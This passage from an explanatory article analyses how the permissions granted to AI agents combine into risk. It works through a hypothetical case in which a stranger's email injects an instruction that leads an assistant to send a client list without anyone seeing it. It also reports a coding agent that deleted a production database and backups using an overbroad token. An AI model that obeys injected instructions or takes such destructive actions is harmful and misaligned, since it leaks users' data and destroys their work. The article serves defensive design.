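Official work on these problems is at an early stage. Shajari cites a 2026 concept paper in which NIST, the US standards agency, identified the changing identity and authorization of agents as an emerging problem for standards.

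The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops standards for the internet, has drafts on the subject. One covers how agents identify themselves, how information about a delegation travels with a request, and how a service can reduce an agent's privileges while the agent is working. Another describes signals that would prompt services to reconsider an agent's access after a relevant change. Drafts can change or lapse, and services don't have to follow them.

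Such standards would make it practical to recognise the same agent across several services and withdraw its access from all of them. People would still have to decide how much authority is too much. Amazon's cloud business already offers a tool that checks each agent request against a written policy, but someone has to anticipate dangerous combinations and write rules against them.

### A ledger for one assistant

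Suppose a self-employed consultant gives an AI assistant six permissions in one year. The assistant is invented, but each permission has appeared in a released product. The last column counts the new pairs each permission forms with the earlier ones.

| Month | Permission | The consultant's reason | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Read mail | Find a lost hotel booking | 0 |
| March | Browse while signed in | File an insurance claim | 1 |
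| May | Edit files | Update the client list | 2 |
| July | Send messages | Confirm an appointment | 3 |
| September | Start when mail arrives | Sort requests from clients | 4 |
| November | Use automated approval | Stop the constant prompts | 5 |

Each decision is reasonable, but the six reviews cover none of the 15 possible pairs of decisions. In November the consultant considers whether a second model can be trusted to check the assistant's actions, but not what relying on that check means for an assistant that strangers can now give tasks to.

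In December a stranger sends an email that looks like a request from an auditor. It contains an instruction to reply with the current client list.

1. The email's arrival starts a run while the consultant is asleep.
2. The assistant reads the email, mistakes the instruction for part of its job, and writes a reply containing the list.
3. It already has permission to send messages, so it proposes to send the reply.
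4. The second model reviews the action. If it wrongly approves, the reply goes out.

A stranger's email has led the assistant to send a message, and no one saw either before the message went out. The permissions from July, September and November are enough to allow this. The earlier permissions make it worse because they let the assistant include older mail and files in its reply.

Without the July permission, the reply would have remained a draft. Without the September one, the assistant would have read the email only during a task the consultant had started, when the consultant would have been more likely to notice something odd. Without the November one, the consultant would have found, in the morning, a request showing the recipient and text.

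Even a careful review of all 15 pairs of permissions might have missed this, because it takes three together. Six permissions form 20 groups of three, and 57 combinations of two or more. Twenty permissions form 1,140 groups of three, and nobody will review them all.

A usable ledger of an AI system's permissions would record whether each one lets in material from outsiders, whether it lets anything out, and whether it lets the system work without a person starting or approving the task. When someone adds a permission, the software needs to compare it only with the combined record of these facts for the permissions already granted. The ledger should also record who granted each permission, for what purpose, when it expires and when the system last used it.

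Ledger entries have to describe what a permission allows, whatever its name or purpose. An assistant with permission to browse while signed in can also send information out, for example by typing the client list into a web form. In another incident that Wang and colleagues collected, an access token issued for managing web domains also allowed its holder to delete live data. A coding agent used it to delete a company's production database and backups in about nine seconds. A ledger entry that listed the token under "domain management" would not have shown that it allowed deletion.

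Expiry dates would shorten the consultant's ledger. If the browsing and file permissions had expired once the insurance claim and the client list update were done, four permissions would have remained, forming six pairs. But the three permissions that let the stranger's email trigger a reply would still have been active, because the consultant was using them.

The vendor is the obvious choice to maintain the ledger, since its software already enforces the permissions, but it may not know about all of them. The consultant might have set some with the mail provider, and an employee's permissions might also depend on settings that an administrator controls.

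### A rule for the November decision

The following rule would have required a fresh decision in November:

*If a new permission would let material from an outsider start a run that sends something out without any person seeing it first, the permission does not apply to such runs until the account holder has decided on that combination.*

Automated approval would still have started in November for the consultant's other work. When an incoming email started a run, the assistant would have kept drafting replies and holding them for approval. The consultant would have seen a notice warning that a stranger's email could now make the assistant send a message nobody had read. The notice would have offered three choices: keep approving these replies, let the assistant reply without approval to existing contacts but without attachments, or let it reply without approval to anyone. If the consultant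 chose nothing, the assistant would keep holding the replies. The choice would lapse after 90 days, or earlier if the assistant gained another way to send information out.

This would be an authorization point for the combination. In Armesto and Kolb's terms, the rule is an example of the test G for a whole sequence.

The time the consultant spends depends on which replies need approval. If incoming mail leads to ten replies a day and each takes 15 seconds to check, approving them all takes about ten hours over 240 working days, and clients who write at night wait until morning. Faced with ten similar requests a day, the consultant may also stop reading them, and approving them unread adds very little protection. Letting the assistant reply without approval only to existing contacts takes less time and is easier to enforce, since ordinary software can compare an address with a list, but this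 protection fails if an attacker takes over a contact's account. Letting the assistant reply to anyone takes only a minute of the consultant's time every three months, but the only protection it adds is that the consultant has considered the risk.

The vendor would also face a drawback, because people who turn on automated approval to avoid questions would be asked another one. Nearly everyone who wanted automatic replies would see it, including people whose assistants only confirm that a message has arrived.

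The rule is worth the trouble even if good models rarely obey hidden instructions. None of the 720 attempts to hijack Claude models in auto mode succeeded, but a test of that size can't rule out a success rate of up to about 0.4%. If a million assistants each received one hostile email a day and only one attempt in 10,000 worked, assistants would send 100 unseen messages a day because of strangers' instructions. The rule would also catch ordinary mistakes, such as a reply that sends one client's prices to another.

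The rule would not catch everything an outsider's email could trigger. For example, the assistant might delete or alter the consultant's files without sending anything out. A second rule could cover that, but each added rule gives the consultant another question to answer, so a vendor would have to reserve them for combinations that can do serious harm.
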